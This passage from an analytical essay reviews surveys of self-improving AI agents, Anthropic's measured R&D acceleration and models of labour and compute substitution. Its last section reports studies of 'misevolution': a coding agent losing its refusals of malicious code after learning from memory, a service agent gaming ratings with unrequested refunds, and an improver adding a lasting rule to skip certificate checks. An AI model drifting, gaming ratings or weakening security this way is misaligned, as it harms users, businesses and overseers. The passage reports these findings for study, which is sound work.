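Anthropic and Google used different indices, and only Anthropic's figure came from outside evaluators, so the figures don't show that Anthropic is accelerating and Google is not.

### Why a company does not fit the categories

In the formula used by Liu and colleagues, an improver turns each version of its target into the next. That works for the billing agent. Applied to an AI company, the same terms become very broad:

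| Term | Billing agent | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | A notes file | The next model, training code and internal tools |
| Feedback | A failed test | Benchmarks, experiments, customers and the judgement of staff |
| Improver | A procedure for writing rules | Researchers, current models, computers and a budget |
| Version | One after each new rule | Many projects that overlap |

The third row is the most problematic. A company can strengthen its improver by hiring researchers or renting another data centre, and neither is self-improvement by an AI system. If it also gives its researchers a better model, the label "improver" covers all three changes.

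The fourth row is hard to fit into the formulas because no single version *k* turns into version *k* + 1. A company may use one model to write code, test a second and train a third, while hundreds of people change the software that all three depend on.

Loop closure, from the July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues, is easier to adapt, because a company could report what share of its work falls into each category. Anthropic released a similar figure in September, along with other measures of the pace of development, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The last of these is sensitive. METR had planned to check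 how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment.

Limited access explains most of this omission. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can observe work inside the leading laboratories only through what the laboratories publish, which hides the most advanced part of the field. They also call for better measurement of self-improvement for use in governance, which they consider the field's most neglected area. Academic surveys from July can't fairly be blamed for missing data that METR saw in October and mostly couldn't publish. But full access wouldn't fix the categories, because none of the schemes can distinguish a better model from a larger staff.

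### What experiments on agents do better

The surveys have good reason to rely on agent experiments, because researchers can control them. MetaRSI-v1's developers could copy a system, give each copy a different improver and compare the results. Researchers can't copy Anthropic as it was in October 2025 and rerun the year without its AI tools. METR had to compare the company with its own past, so METR's 80% figure is a judgement about how the year would have gone without those tools. The billing company had the same difficulty with its monthly records, because the agent and the improver changed together.

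A company could still test parts of the process by giving an older model to some randomly chosen research teams and a newer one to others, with the same computing budget, and comparing their progress over a month. That would measure the model's contribution to those projects, but not slower effects, such as a company reorganising its work around better agents.

The surveys are also biased toward tasks with answers that are easy to check, and relying on company figures wouldn't remove that bias. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures that are concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get no outside tools, although there was little early data for comparison.

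### Whether AI labour can replace computing power

An AI researcher needs computers both to run on and to test its ideas. If a company has ten times as much research labour but can't run more experiments, it may produce ten times as many ideas without learning any faster which ones work.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for research output is

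$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

*L* is research labour, from people or AI, and *C* is the computing power for experiments. Both start at 1, and the equal weights are only for illustration. If computing power stays the same while labour grows, output depends heavily on σ:

| Research labour | Output if σ is 0 | Output if σ is 1 | Output if σ is 2.58 |
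|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1 | 32 | 330 |

In the first column, computing power is a complete bottleneck. In the last, enough AI labour can largely make up for the shortage.

In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys much more computing per researcher when computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the two are probably good substitutes. Their baseline model gave an elasticity of about 2.58, but their other model gave a value close to zero.

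The results conflict because the models measure computing power differently. The baseline model uses the total computing power available for research, which became much cheaper. The alternative uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its leading AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each full-scale experiment became more expensive, even as the price of a single calculation fell.

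Which model is better depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Total computing power is the better measure if techniques that work on small AI models nearly always work on large ones, but the number of large experiments matters more if many ideas fail only at full scale. Data from four companies aren't enough to show which is true. The estimates also assume that the companies chose the cheapest combination of staff and computers, which is doubtful in a field where both can be hard to get.

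Later calculations mostly assume a value between the two. Cotra uses a model in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally and σ is 1. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so AI would have to speed up algorithmic discovery roughly two to three times to double overall progress. With computing power unchanged, research labour would have to grow by the square of that speed-up, a factor of about four to nine. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that researchers at Anthropic may now need to work about ten times as fast. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report, though such reports are weak evidence.

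Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions whether computing power stayed unchanged. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to buy them more computers, since otherwise their ideas would wait in a queue. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Suppose AI makes a company's research labour four times as productive, and the company responds by providing four times as much research computing:

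| | Same research computing | Four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Same labour | 1 | 1.9 |
| Four times as much labour | 2.1 | 4 |

The extra labour alone would only about double progress. Tadepalli argues that accounting for research computing reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. METR's confidence about computing power doesn't rule this out, because METR was referring to the computing used to train models, and Tadepalli to the computing used to test ideas.

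How to divide the credit depends partly on what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought the computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI arguably caused that part of the acceleration too. But Tadepalli favours restricting research computing, and for a government considering that, the lower figure is more relevant because it shows how much of the gain depends on computers that a rule could limit.

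METR's result is limited evidence about which of Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates of σ is right. If σ were zero and research computing had grown only at its old rate, no amount of AI labour could have sped up Anthropic's algorithmic progress, so an acceleration caused by AI would count against the lower estimate. If research computing also grew faster, the acceleration is compatible with either estimate. The public evidence doesn't settle how fast research computing grew.

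Surveys that catalogue ways to change an agent can reasonably leave this out, since a reader who wants to know how an agent can repair its tools doesn't need an estimate of σ. The gap is more serious in surveys that also discuss where recursive self-improvement may lead. Chen and colleagues name computing power as one of the limits on open-ended self-improvement, but neither of their axes covers it or chip progress. These schemes record what changes and what guides the change, but the pace may depend on an input that the agent does not change.

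### Harm that arrives with improvement

An agent can get better at its task while getting worse in some other way. Shao, Ren and colleagues, in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), call this "misevolution" and look for it in the model, memory, tools and workflow. These nearly match the parts that Gao and colleagues use to classify improvements.

Researchers compared models' safety before and after self-training. To test the effect of memory, they let agents build up experience and then gave them harmful requests. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code at first, but only 54.4% after it had learned from its own past work. The share of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had planted harmful examples in its memory, but its record of completed coding jobs may have made it more inclined to complete the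 next one.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. In another of their examples, a customer-service agent learns from past ratings that refunds please customers, and starts offering refunds nobody asked for. Its ratings could keep rising while the company loses money. An agent that adds to its own tools may write or download a program with a security flaw and keep using it. A workflow that produces better code can also make the agent more willing to write harmful code.

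Such changes can outlast their cause. Pu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, which can rewrite its own improver:

1. The researchers included tasks that used self-signed certificates. A certificate lets a program confirm which server it has reached, but no outside authority vouches for a self-signed one, so the usual check fails.
2. The improver responded by adding a lasting instruction to skip the check.
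3. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks that had nothing to do with the original ones.
4. They continued to do so even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

The fourth step is the most worrying. A program that skips the security check still works, so a clean benchmark that measures only whether programs work gives the improver no incentive to remove the instruction. Removing it would require a test for insecure connections or a person who reads the instructions.

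The surveys vary in how much of this evidence they include. Fang and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both call for repeated safety tests as an agent changes. Pu and colleagues go much further, covering fairness, security, privacy and human control as well as performance. They also rate how deeply eleven other surveys analyse these topics, and credit both Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues with "explicit but limited discussion" of trustworthiness. That judgement seems fair, although Pu and colleagues give their own survey full marks throughout, much as Ren and colleagues did with theirs.

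Two of the eleven surveys focus on the safety of agents that change. One, by Gong and others, sorts risks by the part of the system that changes. The other follows safety failures as an agent saves and reuses material, and warns that harmless material can become risky when it lasts longer, applies more widely or gains more authority. For example, a note to skip a certificate check might be fine for one test server but dangerous as a rule for every server.

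This omission is mainly a fault in the categories. The experiments are public and cover the same agents and parts as the surveys. A scheme that sorts methods by what changes, when and how gives two memory systems the same label even if one makes the agent much more willing to write malicious code. Adding safety as another part of the agent wouldn't help, because the harm comes from changes to the existing parts. Recording which properties each method's developers tested before and after the change would be more useful. The coding agent's entry would then list its success rate on ordinary work next to its refusal rate, with a blank for anything nobody had checked.
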